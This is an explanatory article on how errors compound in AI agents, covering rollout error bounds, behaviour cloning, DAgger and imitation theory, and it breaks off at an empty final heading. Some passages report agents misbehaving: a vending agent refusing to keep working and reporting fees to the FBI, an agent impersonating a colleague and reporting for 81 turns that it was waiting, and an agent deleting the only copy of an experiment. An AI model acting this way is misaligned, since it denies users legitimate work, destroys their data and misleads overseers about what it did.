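# How errors compound when agents plan on their own earlier predictions

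## Agents that act on their own earlier predictions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. On any task longer than a few steps, the agent works partly from its own earlier output, such as a forecast of its last action's result, a model's simulation of a plan, or a conclusion it wrote down. Some of this output will be wrong. Compounding error is the growth of error over a run because earlier errors change the inputs or situations of later steps. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms also act on internal forecasts, carrying "working models" of the world and trying out actions on them first. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the modern idea of a learned simulator to his proposal.

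In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and instructed a second program, a sub-agent, to stock the machine. Suppliers confirmed each order with an expected delivery date. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. It told the sub-agent to restock, and the sub-agent reported errors because the goods were not there.

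A late delivery fully explained those errors, but the agent's emails described a system failure. The agent had also misread the rules, believing that the business would end after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives and announced that the business had closed. The simulation kept charging $2 a day, which the agent considered theft from a closed business and reported to the FBI. When the program prompted it to continue, it refused because it believed there was no business to run, although it still had $476. Backlund and Petersson point out that the agent could have solved the original problem by waiting for the email announcing the delivery or checking the inventory later.

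That model is long out of date. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models a harder test with twenty machines. All 15 runs made money over 180 simulated days, but four of the five models earned less than a simple rule-based program. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, deliveries in this successor to the original test can arrive late or not at all, so an agent that treats an expected date as a fact will be wrong more often.

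An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Textbooks such as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) write the policy as π, the state of the environment as s and the action as a. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent acts or predicts. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, treat it as a property of the task, the number of decisions the task requires. A run can take many more. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. An early error may therefore also lengthen the run, giving the agent more steps in which to make later errors.

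One-step error is the error of a single prediction or action when its input is correct. For the vending agent, it might be how far off a forecast of tomorrow's stock is when today's count is right. To look a week ahead, the agent can feed tomorrow's forecast back into the same model to predict the day after, and so on. This sequence of predictions is called a rollout, and only the first prediction is based on an actual stock count.

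An agent acts in open loop when it follows a fixed plan without checking the current state, and in closed loop when it chooses each action from fresh observations. The agent acted in open loop when it sent the sub-agent to restock because a certain date had arrived. Checking the inventory first would have closed the loop. Fresh observations are not always enough, though, since the sub-agent's error report was a fresh observation and the agent took it as evidence of a system failure.

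### Three routes from an early error to a later one

An early error can change the situation the agent is in. If a robot turns a few degrees too far, even a perfect next decision has to start from the wrong heading. The agent may also handle the new situation badly. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift in the states under which the agent makes its later decisions, which raises the likelihood of further errors. The difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those its own behaviour brings about is usually called distribution shift. It is a particular concern for agents that learn by imitating an expert, because the expert's recordings may contain few examples of recovering from errors.

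An error can also spread before the agent acts, when one prediction becomes the input to the next. This happens in rollouts from a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) writes a long forecast as the model applied repeatedly to its own output, f(… f(f(s, a₁), a₂) …), so each prediction carries the errors of all the earlier ones.

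An error can also become a premise in later reasoning. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting would have been sensible if Alex had received the question. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over many turns, classifies such cases as "cascade errors", in which a step is correct in itself but fails because an earlier intermediate result was wrong.

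These routes call for different repairs. A fresh measurement is enough to stop a rollout from drifting, since the next forecast can start from the measured state. The robot can use the same measurement to detect that it is in the wrong place, but it still has to move back. An agent can keep a false premise through any number of observations if it never checks the premise against them. In the Alex Turner run, two observations contained the evidence of the mistake, and the agent acted on neither. Even if the agent had corrected the premise, the account would have stayed renamed in a system that other people used.

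### Accumulation, compounding and the fatal error

Errors sometimes add up without each new one being larger than the last, which is called error accumulation. Someone who paces out a distance with strides that are each a centimetre short will be half a metre short after fifty strides. If each stride is instead a centimetre too long or too short at random, the errors partly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of strides, to about seven centimetres after fifty. *Leaky-integrator reconstruction* (2026) found growth close to this rate in programs that forecast a series by predicting each change and adding the changes together. Their error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.44, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root.

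Errors compound when mistakes in earlier steps make later steps less accurate. *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion* (2026), a theoretical paper on models that generate sequences in stages, distinguishes this from errors that only add up. If each step is evaluated as though all previous steps had been exact, an early error doesn't affect the later ones, and the total is a sum of separate errors. But an early error can lead to contexts in which later steps are less accurate, and this effect is included when the steps are evaluated in the contexts that the model's own output creates.

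*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its software-engineering runs, an agent's step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of that gap could come from difficult tasks, where wrong steps would cluster anyway. But the language models used to classify the mistakes labeled about 61% of those in the last third of a run as consequences of earlier mistakes, compared with 42% in the first third.

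A single error can be fatal without growing. In another run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. For errors like this, the important quantity is the chance that one occurs. If each step carries an independent 1% risk, the agent has about a 60% chance of getting through fifty steps. People often call this compounding too, because the probabilities multiply, but the calculation doesn't involve one error making another worse.

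The literature often uses one word for all three. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use "history error accumulation" as a failure category for compounding mistakes carried over from prior steps. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes small errors that "accumulate" and calls the result "cascading errors". *Geometric integrators for multiplicative viscoplasticity* (2009), a paper on the numerical simulation of materials, uses "error accumulation" only for a bound whose multiplier grows with time. It finds no accumulation in a sufficiently stable system, even though every step adds a new error. Because usage varies, the mechanism an author describes is a safer guide than the term.

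### How an inherited error grows

Whether errors add or compound depends on the model's Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how much the model can stretch a difference between its inputs. If two states are a distance x apart, the model's predictions from them are at most L × x apart. For a rollout that starts from the true state, let d(t) be the distance between the predicted and true states after t steps, and let e be the largest one-step error.

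At the next step the prediction can be wrong for two reasons. The model starts from the wrong state, which contributes at most L × d(t), and it would have missed by up to e even from the right one. Therefore

d(t+1) ≤ L × d(t) + e.

Since d(0) = 0, the distance is at most e after one step, e + Le after two and e + Le + L²e after three. After H steps the bound is

d(H) ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

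When L is exactly 1, the fraction is undefined, but the sum is H times e. *SJEPA* (2026) states the result in this form, with an extra term for a rollout that starts from a wrong state. *ATLAS* (2026) applies the same sum to all the plans an agent is comparing, which matters because a planner needs usable forecasts for the plans it rejects as well as the one it picks.

Suppose that the one-step error is 0.01. The bound then depends on L and on the number of steps as follows.

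| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

After fifty steps, the bound is about 0.10 in one case and 11.6 in another, although the one-step error is the same in both. The growth factor L can therefore matter more than the accuracy of a single prediction. Lowering L from 1.1 to 1 reduces the bound from 11.6 to 0.5 with no gain in accuracy, while the same reduction through accuracy alone would require each prediction to be about 23 times better. Tests on short rollouts can miss this difference, because the bounds in the three cases are still similar after ten steps, as the top row of the table shows.

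The value of L also determines which errors contribute most to the total. When L is 1.1, the first eight of the fifty errors make up more than half of the total because they have had the most time to grow. When L is 0.9, the last seven make up more than half, and the first error has shrunk to almost nothing. A system is called stable when the effect of a small disturbance fades with time, as it does in this second case. The total can never exceed e/(1 − L), here 0.1, however long the rollout.

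The formula gives an upper bound. Real errors are often smaller because they may point in different directions and cancel, because L describes the worst stretching anywhere in the region considered, and because physical limits cap some errors, as when a robot's position in a room cannot be wrong by more than the size of the room. However, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the bound for environments with random outcomes and showed that it is tight when the model is linear and deterministic. They also showed that the real environment's stretching factor can replace the model's if it is smaller, provided the model is equally accurate in every state. A learned model may not meet this condition easily, since it has usually been trained on only some states.

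Much the same reasoning applies when the error is a physical deviation. L is then the factor by which the deviation grows at each step, and in closed loop it depends partly on the policy. For example, L is smaller when a driver steers back towards the middle of the lane than when the driver holds the wheel still. The recursion fits false premises less well. "Alex has received the question" is either true or false, so the error had no size that could grow during the 81 turns of waiting.

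### Chance and ignorance

The one-step error e comes from both chance, called aleatoric uncertainty, and the agent's lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the agent learns. The vending simulator of Shi and colleagues contains both kinds. The number of purchases on a given day is a random draw that no agent could know in advance. How much customers like a product and how strongly they react to its price are hidden settings that the agent can estimate from its sales.

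Errors from ignorance and errors from chance also grow differently over a long run. If a vending machine sells ten cans a day on average and the agent running it estimates eleven, that mistake alone makes its forecast of total sales fifty cans too high after fifty days. If each day's sales are an independent draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting purchases, chance alone would typically put the total off by about 22 cans. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) gives the general rule for errors that add. One fixed error repeated H times leads to an expected squared error of H²v, while H independent errors lead to Hv, where v is the variance of a single error. Error from ignorance therefore grows faster, but better data can fix it. Correcting the estimate to ten removes the fifty-can error, but the typical 22-can error from chance remains, and the agent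 can only hedge against it, for example by holding spare stock.

Busy spells in the simulator tend to last several days, so errors due to chance cancel less. Errors due to ignorance shrink only if the agent sees evidence about what it does not know, however much time passes, and its own forecasts affect what it sees. Sales in the simulator cannot exceed the stock on the shelf, and customers who leave empty-handed do not appear in the records. An agent that expects to sell five cans of a drink, and stocks five, may sell exactly five on a day when twenty people wanted one. If it expects to sell none, it will not stock the drink, and recorded sales will stay at zero, matching its forecast.

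## Imitation when the choices are discrete

An agent that learns by copying an expert has a similar gap in its evidence, because the recordings contain only situations the expert got into. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's recorded action from the state, much as a program learns to recognise dog breeds from labelled photographs. Supervised learning relies on later cases resembling the training cases. That can hold for photographs, since mislabelling one does not change the next, but a cloned policy's mistakes can lead it into states unlike those in the recordings, a problem called distribution shift.

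In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) tried cloning on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person drove laps on a track that floats in space. The cloned policy fell off, and recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike, so the policy learned little about recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from further back, so the recordings did not cover what to do right next to one.

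### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much this can hurt performance. Suppose a task has H steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Let e be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits.

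Until its first error, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kind of state that the recordings cover. The chance that the first error comes at step t is therefore no more than the policy's error rate at that step on the expert's states. Afterwards the training data may say nothing about the states the policy meets. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which is H − t + 1 in total. If the error rate is e at each step, the expected extra cost is at most

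eH + e(H − 1) + … + e = eH(H + 1)/2.

With e = 0.001 and H = 100, the bound is 5.05. If each error affected only its own step, it would be 0.1. Fewer than 10% of runs contain any error, but in those that do, the first error comes about halfway through on average and can ruin the fifty or so steps that remain. Doubling the horizon to 200 roughly quadruples the bound, to 20.1.

Ross and Bagnell's own bound is eH², or 10 in this example. It is about twice as large because e is an average, and the errors may all come early. A policy that errs only on the first step, in 10% of runs, also has an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps. If that error ruins the whole run, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

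This can happen with just three states: a start, a road and a ditch. The expert always drives from the start onto the road and stays there at no cost. The clone does the same in 90% of runs and otherwise turns into the ditch, where every step has a cost of 1. Since the recordings contain no steps from the ditch, a policy that stays there forever fits them as well as one that drives straight out. Ross and Bagnell's proof that the bound is tight uses an example with the same arithmetic, in which the policy incurs cost H with probability eH and otherwise incurs the same cost as the expert.

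Ross and colleagues also give a formula, due to Kääriäinen, for the average number of mistakes made by a program that predicts each symbol in a sequence from its own last output. The formula applies when there are two symbols and a wrong output makes all the following ones wrong until a second error flips the sequence back. At an error rate of 0.001 on correct inputs, the program makes an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps. In a very long sequence, about half of its outputs are wrong, so the number of mistakes grows quadratically only while errors are still rare.

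### DAgger and recoverability

The recordings lack examples from the ditch, and the obvious remedy is to collect some. Ross and colleagues do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits a first policy to the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. For every state in that run, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there.
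4. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the learner keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, because a poor first policy may otherwise spend its runs in states that a better policy would never reach.

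In Super Tux Kart, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds the policy no longer fell off the track. In the Mario game, DAgger learned to get unstuck from obstacles because its early policies had got stuck and the expert had labelled those states. The gain was smaller in a handwriting test, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program read words letter by letter and used its guess at the previous letter as one of its inputs, but most of the input was the image of the current letter, which an earlier mistake could not change.

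To see why the new labels help, suppose the policy errs with probability e on the states it visits itself. Let the policy act for the first t steps of a run and the expert for the rest. Increasing t by one gives the policy one more action, which can raise the expected loss only if it differs from the expert's. Suppose a single wrong action adds at most μ to the expected loss when the expert takes over afterwards. Then each additional step under the policy adds at most eμ, so the policy's expected loss over all H steps exceeds the expert's by at most μeH. This bound is linear in H as long as μ does not grow with H.

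The quantity μ measures recoverability. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define it as

μ = the largest value of Q(x, expert's action) − Q(x, a), or 0 if that is larger,

over all states x, actions a and steps. Here Q(x, a) is the expected reward from that step to the end if the agent takes action a in state x and the expert makes every later choice. A small μ means that mistakes are easy to recover from.

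In a driving task, a car might earn 1 for each step it stays on the road. If the road runs through flat fields and the expert can always get back within three steps of a wrong turn, μ is 3. With e = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.3 over 100 steps and 0.6 over 200. If the road runs along a cliff, a wrong turn at the first step loses all the reward, so μ is 100 for the 100-step run and 200 for the 200-step run. The bounds are then 10 and 40, the same as eH². DAgger can still make wrong turns rarer on the cliff road, but the expert has no useful action to suggest after the car goes over the edge.

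A cliff does not always make μ large, however. The kart can fall off its track at any point, but the game puts it back in the centre, so it loses only a little time. μ also depends on the choice of reward. If the loss is the number of steps on which the policy disagrees with the expert, μ is at most 1 even beside a real cliff, because the disagreements end once the expert takes over. The definition can also be too pessimistic. It uses the worst state anywhere in the task, so one cliff can make μ large even for a policy that never drives near it. The version in Ross and colleagues' theorem avoids this by counting only states that the policy can reach.

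Recoverability alone does not ensure that a cloned policy will recover. In the three-state example, the expert might be able to leave the ditch in a single step, which would make μ about 2, but the clone could still stay there for the whole run. Given enough rounds, roughly in proportion to H, DAgger is guaranteed to find a policy whose error on its own states is close to the lowest that any single policy in its class could achieve on all the states collected. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the bound depends on that achievable error. If no policy in the class can handle both the road and the ditch, e remains large.

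### Counting runs instead of steps

Foster and colleagues showed that these results do not justify the natural conclusion that cloning compounds errors and interaction with the expert prevents it. Ross and Bagnell's bound treats e as fixed, but e depends on how much data the learner has seen, and each recording provides evidence about a complete run.

A simplified version of their argument needs only a deterministic expert and a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's. If a candidate would depart from the expert somewhere in a share ρ of runs, the chance that it agrees with all of n independent recordings of the expert is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With 1,000 deterministic candidates and 1,000 recordings, there is a 95% chance that every candidate that agrees with all the recordings departs from the expert in less than 1% of runs, however long the runs are.

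A run with a departure loses at most R, the most reward that a run can earn, so the expected loss is below 1% of R. When every step can earn up to 1, R equals the horizon H, and this bound grows linearly, from 1 over 100 steps to 2 over 200. If the rewards are normalised so that a whole run earns at most 1, the bound does not depend on the horizon.

This argument needs no data from the states the learned policy reaches on its own. Until the policy first departs from the expert, both take the same actions in the same states, so the share of runs with a departure is the same whichever is in control. After a departure, the policy can act as badly as possible without breaking the bound, because the bound already counts any run with a departure as a total loss.

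The quadratic bound is still correct, but holding the per-step error rate e fixed while the run length H grows allows the policy to fail in more runs. At e = 0.001, for example, it can make an error in about 10% of 100-step runs and 18% of 200-step runs. A policy that departs from the expert in 18% of runs has only about a 2% chance of agreeing with all twenty recordings of the expert, so training would probably rule it out. With a fixed number of recordings, the rate of first errors per step has to fall as runs get longer.

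Foster and colleagues' main result uses the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for training language models. If the policy gave probability p to the action that the expert took, the penalty is log(1/p). Adding these penalties over a run is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the policy with the lowest total is the one that makes the complete recorded runs most likely. For a deterministic expert, they prove that the loss of reward is at most

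8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Counting wrong actions, as in the simplified argument, gives a similar guarantee if the policy fits the recordings perfectly. It is more fragile, though, because a small leftover training error can cost H times as much as it does under logarithmic loss.

The guarantee requires the policy class Π to contain the expert. It also requires log|Π| not to grow with the horizon H, which is plausible when the same parameters choose the action at every step, as in a single neural network. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H and the loss is quadratic again. Discrete choices also matter, because a learner can hardly ever match a continuous steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie,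 2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with H when actions are continuous.

The table gives Foster and colleagues' guarantees for tasks in which the reward at each step is at most 1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the policy class.

| Expert and policy class | Loss with cloning | Loss with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | H/n | μH/n |
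| Deterministic expert, separate parameters for each step | H²/n | μH/n |
| Stochastic expert, shared parameters | H/√n | No better in the worst case |

DAgger has a clear advantage only in the middle row, and most practical systems share parameters across steps. For the first row, Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states and two actions in which no algorithm can do better than order H/n, even if it can query the expert and μ is 1. They also give examples where interaction helps for other reasons. In one, the expert's first action is very complicated to imitate, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. A cloning algorithm has to learn the complicated action, while DAgger can learn the correction instead.

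A stochastic expert, who might pass a tree sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, is harder to copy than a deterministic one. One different action no longer proves that a candidate policy is wrong, so ruling out bad candidates takes more recordings. Halving the loss takes about four times as many recordings, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert. When every step can earn 1, the number of recordings needed to reach a given loss can grow in proportion to H², for interactive methods as well as cloning. The growth becomes linear in H if no single action, better or worse than the expert's, can change the expected result by more than a fixed amount.

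To test the theory, Foster and colleagues recorded a trained neural network, then trained a second network of the same design from random weights to copy it. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks to the right, and in the Atari shooting game BeamRider. They normalised rewards, so the theory predicted that the horizon would have no effect. In Walker2d, the loss stayed roughly constant, even though the actions are continuous. In BeamRider, the loss fell slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples.

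Their text-generation test came out differently. A small language model had to complete strings containing three kinds of bracket, closing the brackets in the right order, and earned 1 for a valid string. With the number of recordings held fixed, the clone did worse on longer strings. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder with length, so that copying the expert requires a more complex policy. As evidence, they show that a measure of the size of the expert network's weights also grew with length, though this measure is only a rough proxy for complexity. Many long tasks are also more complicated than short ones, and for those the theory does not imply that the loss stays constant as length grows.

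### When the learner cannot copy the expert

The claim that cloning compounds errors by nature is therefore too strong, at least for discrete choices. But Foster and colleagues gave the learner and the expert the same network design, so the learner could in principle copy the expert exactly. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, point out that exact copying is often impossible. A human driver can understand a hand gesture that a car's sensors miss, and a humanoid robot's body does not move exactly like a person's. A policy class that does not contain the expert's policy is called misspecified, and more recordings cannot remove the resulting error.

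The early game experiments fit this description. The Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, whereas the learner saw only features of the current and recent images and chose each button with a linear rule. Probably no policy of that kind could have copied the planner. Adding recordings did not help, although under Foster and colleagues' assumptions the upper bound on the loss would have shrunk in proportion to 1/n. These experiments are good evidence that cloning can fail, but not that it would fail for a learner able to represent the expert.

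In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) calculated how much misspecification can increase a learner's error. They measured error by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard distance between probability distributions, between the learner's complete runs and the expert's. Even when the class contains a policy at a distance of 0.001, training with logarithmic loss may select one whose distance is larger by a factor of order H, the number of steps, or about 0.1 for 100 steps, and in some cases the learner learns nothing useful.

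The recordings contain enough information to avoid this amplification, but the known method is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any training objective that sums a separate loss for each step, including those used in interactive imitation, can lose a factor of order H. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid the problem completely, even for a simple class of sequence models. For sequences that use only two symbols, Rohatgi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that divides the factor by any chosen constant. Under misspecification, errors can therefore compound even with unlimited recordings, partly because preventing this is computationally hard.

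Interaction may still help a learner earn nearly the same reward as the expert, which is a less strict goal than matching the expert's complete runs. A learner that has to make some mistakes should make ones that lose little reward, but recordings of good driving do not show which mistakes those are. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues let the learner find out by practising in the environment, using a reward inferred from the expert's behaviour, without querying the expert. To save time, their algorithm starts the practice from states in the expert's recordings. They prove that this avoids quadratic compounding if the learner's class of policies is expressive enough to make certain local improvements. However, the learner must be able to reach the starting states. A robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get there, so practising from that point would be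 wasted. In their experiments, adding starting states from other data that better matched the learner's abilities improved the results.

Interaction can also be worthwhile when the learner could copy the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues count complete runs, but the number of states an expert has to label may be a better measure of the expert's time. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) studies a version of DAgger that asks the expert to label only one state from each run. This version has a better guarantee than cloning if an interactive label takes much less than R/μ times the effort of a recorded step, where R is the most reward a run can earn and μ is the most a single mistake can lose. If R is 1,000 and μ is 10, for example, the threshold is 100. In tests on four simulated robots with 1,000-step runs, the method matched or beat cloning on several tasks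 with half as many labels, although the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

These ideas apply naturally to language-model agents, because developers often train a small model on recordings of a larger one. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that distribution shift then affects the history of the run as well as the files the agent is editing. The model chooses each action from that full history, which includes its own earlier reasoning. The paper proposes letting the small model begin a task and hand over to the larger one at a random turn, so that the training data shows the larger model continuing from the small model's history.

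Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix software bugs, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher. During training, they switched between the student and the teacher turn by turn. The teacher labelled every turn, whichever model had acted, and took fewer of the actions as training went on. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, the smaller student solved 27.3% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% after ordinary cloning. The larger one solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%. Students of the same two sizes that practised entirely on their own runs, with feedback from the teacher, solved 23.4% and 26.2%. Li and colleagues think the teacher's turns helped because a weak student working alone often fails too early to produce useful examples.

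They also measured how far the 4-billion-parameter student's choices differed from the teacher's on the student's own runs. With cloning, the gap first fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training on the teacher's runs continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10 after the initial fall. The later rise under cloning could be because a small model cannot copy a much larger one exactly, but the experiment did not vary the student's capacity separately, so it cannot confirm this.

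## Imitation when the actions are continuous

The guarantees for discrete actions depend on runs in which the learner matches the expert at every step, and such runs almost never occur when actions are continuous. If the expert turns the wheel by 3.217 degrees and the learner turns it by 3.219, that step counts as a wrong action, and so does almost every other step.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that this count is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose the expert's action is an unknown function of a single number between 0 and 1, the function's slope is at most 1, and the learner sees n exact examples. The learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but in the worst case its action on a new input still differs from the expert's with probability 1. Rounding every action to a grid would make exact copying possible again, but it would also add a small error at each step. Small errors are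 unavoidable, so the learner's performance depends on whether they grow or shrink over later steps.

### Stability in open and closed loop

A marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable because it rolls back after a push, while a broomstick balanced on a palm falls unless the hand moves to catch it.

The definition that Simchowitz and colleagues use, exponential incremental input-to-state stability, compares two runs of the same system. One starts in state x₁ and receives actions u₁, u₂ and so on. The other starts in x′₁ and receives u′₁, u′₂ and so on. The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for every such pair of runs and every t,

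‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C(ρᵗ⁻¹‖u₁ − u′₁‖ + ρᵗ⁻²‖u₂ − u′₂‖ + … + ‖uₜ − u′ₜ‖),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between x and x′. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a single action that is off by 0.01 moves the next state by at most 0.01, and the state ten steps after that by at most 0.0035. Errors of that size at every step add up to no more than 0.1, the same limit as for a rollout with L = 0.9. A larger C lets a disturbance grow for a while before it fades.

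In open loop, the definition describes the system alone. In closed loop, u is a disturbance added to the policy's chosen action, so the agent executes π(x) + u. The broomstick is unstable in open loop but can be stable in closed loop when a skilled hand balances it.

Closed-loop stability depends on both the policy and the system, so the expert's closed loop can be stable while the clone's is unstable, even if the two policies nearly agree on every recorded state. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the clone's closed loop is stable, its extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the sum of its action errors over the expert's runs, where L limits how sharply the clone's action changes with the state. This multiplier does not grow with the horizon. But the learner has no information about how the system responds to actions the expert never took, so it may be unable to check whether its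 closed loop is stable.

### Two systems with identical recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues prove their main theorem for a case that looks easy. The system is stable both in open loop and under the expert's control, and it is smooth and deterministic in both cases. The learner must also produce a smooth, deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Let e be the training error a good learner can reach with the available recordings. For any learning method, there is a problem of this kind on which the expected extra cost over H steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴe, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

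The theorem also covers policies that add random noise, provided the noise has the same distribution in every state. It applies to every training method that doesn't interact further with the expert or the environment, even if the method is given the costs.

The proof uses two systems that produce the same recordings. The state consists of two numbers, p and q, and the action of two numbers, u and v. With one choice of the free parameter in the construction, the systems are:

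- **System A:** next p = 1.4p + 0.6q + u, and next q = −0.6p + 0.2q + v
- **System B:** next p = −0.9p + 0.6q + u, and next q = 0.2q + v

If the agent does nothing, both systems settle to zero. In system A, p alone would grow by 40% a step, but a positive p pushes q down, and a negative q then pulls p back.

The expert in system A plays u = −1.4p − 0.6q and v = 0.6p, and the expert in system B plays u = 0.9p − 0.6q and v = 0. Each expert brings p to zero in one step.

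Suppose every recording starts with p = 0. Both experts then play u = −0.6q and v = 0, p stays at zero, and q shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step, so the recordings from A and B are identical. The learner can learn from them to play u = −0.6q, but not how to respond to p.

A smooth policy responds to a small p roughly in proportion, so it plays u = ap − 0.6q for some number a. Each step then multiplies p by 1.4 + a in system A and by −0.9 + a in system B. p shrinks in A only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in B only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a shrinks it in both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, enlarges p by 15% a step in both systems, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after fifty steps. The experts' responses are worse, since each would more than double p at every step in the other's system.

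Doing nothing would have been safe in either system, but it would not have copied the expert. By cancelling the 0.6q term, the learner removes the effect that limited p in system A.

To give the learner a non-zero p, the full construction starts some runs in a separate region where the expert's action follows a complicated curve and takes the state exactly to zero. A learner with limited data gets the curve slightly wrong and ends up with a small p that appears in none of the recordings.

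Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a version of this problem. As training went on, the clone's error on held-out recordings fell while its error in actual runs rose. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the long run, because the system kept their effects from building up.

The theorem shows that such problems exist but does not show that they are common. In the Walker2d test described earlier, the actions were continuous and the clone's loss did not grow with the horizon.

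### What gets around the theorem

A policy with a memory can avoid this problem by comparing successive states, working out which system it is in, and responding accordingly. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this and other solutions with a simpler system that has one number, x, and an unknown sign. For example, let the next x be either 1.2x + u or −1.2x + u, where u is the policy's action. A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x reaches zero within two steps, because one of the two actions must cancel the first term.

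Randomness that depends on the state also works. If the policy picks one of those two actions by a coin toss at each step, it has a 50% chance each time of reaching zero and staying there. Each wrong action multiplies x by 2.4, but the chance of ten in a row is only about 1 in 1,000. A deterministic policy can get the same benefit by switching abruptly between the two actions as x changes size, but it is then no longer smooth. A learner given the dynamics would need none of these methods, since it could restrict itself to policies that stabilise the system.

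When the system is unstable in open loop, these workarounds fail in general. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the expert's closed loop is stable but any learner's error grows in proportion to 2ᴴ until it reaches a ceiling, even if the learner's policy is random, abrupt or based on the entire history. At that rate, an error of one in a million grows to order 1 in about twenty steps. The construction needs a high-dimensional state, but the required dimension grows only logarithmically with H.

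Different recordings can still help. In the example with p and q, a few recordings that started with a small non-zero p would have shown whether the expert responds with −1.4p or 0.9p. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely and smoothly enough around its usual path. The learner then does worse than the expert by at most roughly the training error times H, even if the system is unstable in open loop, as long as the policies are smooth and the expert's closed loop is stable. A good expert rarely produces such widely spread recordings by itself.

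### Acting in chunks

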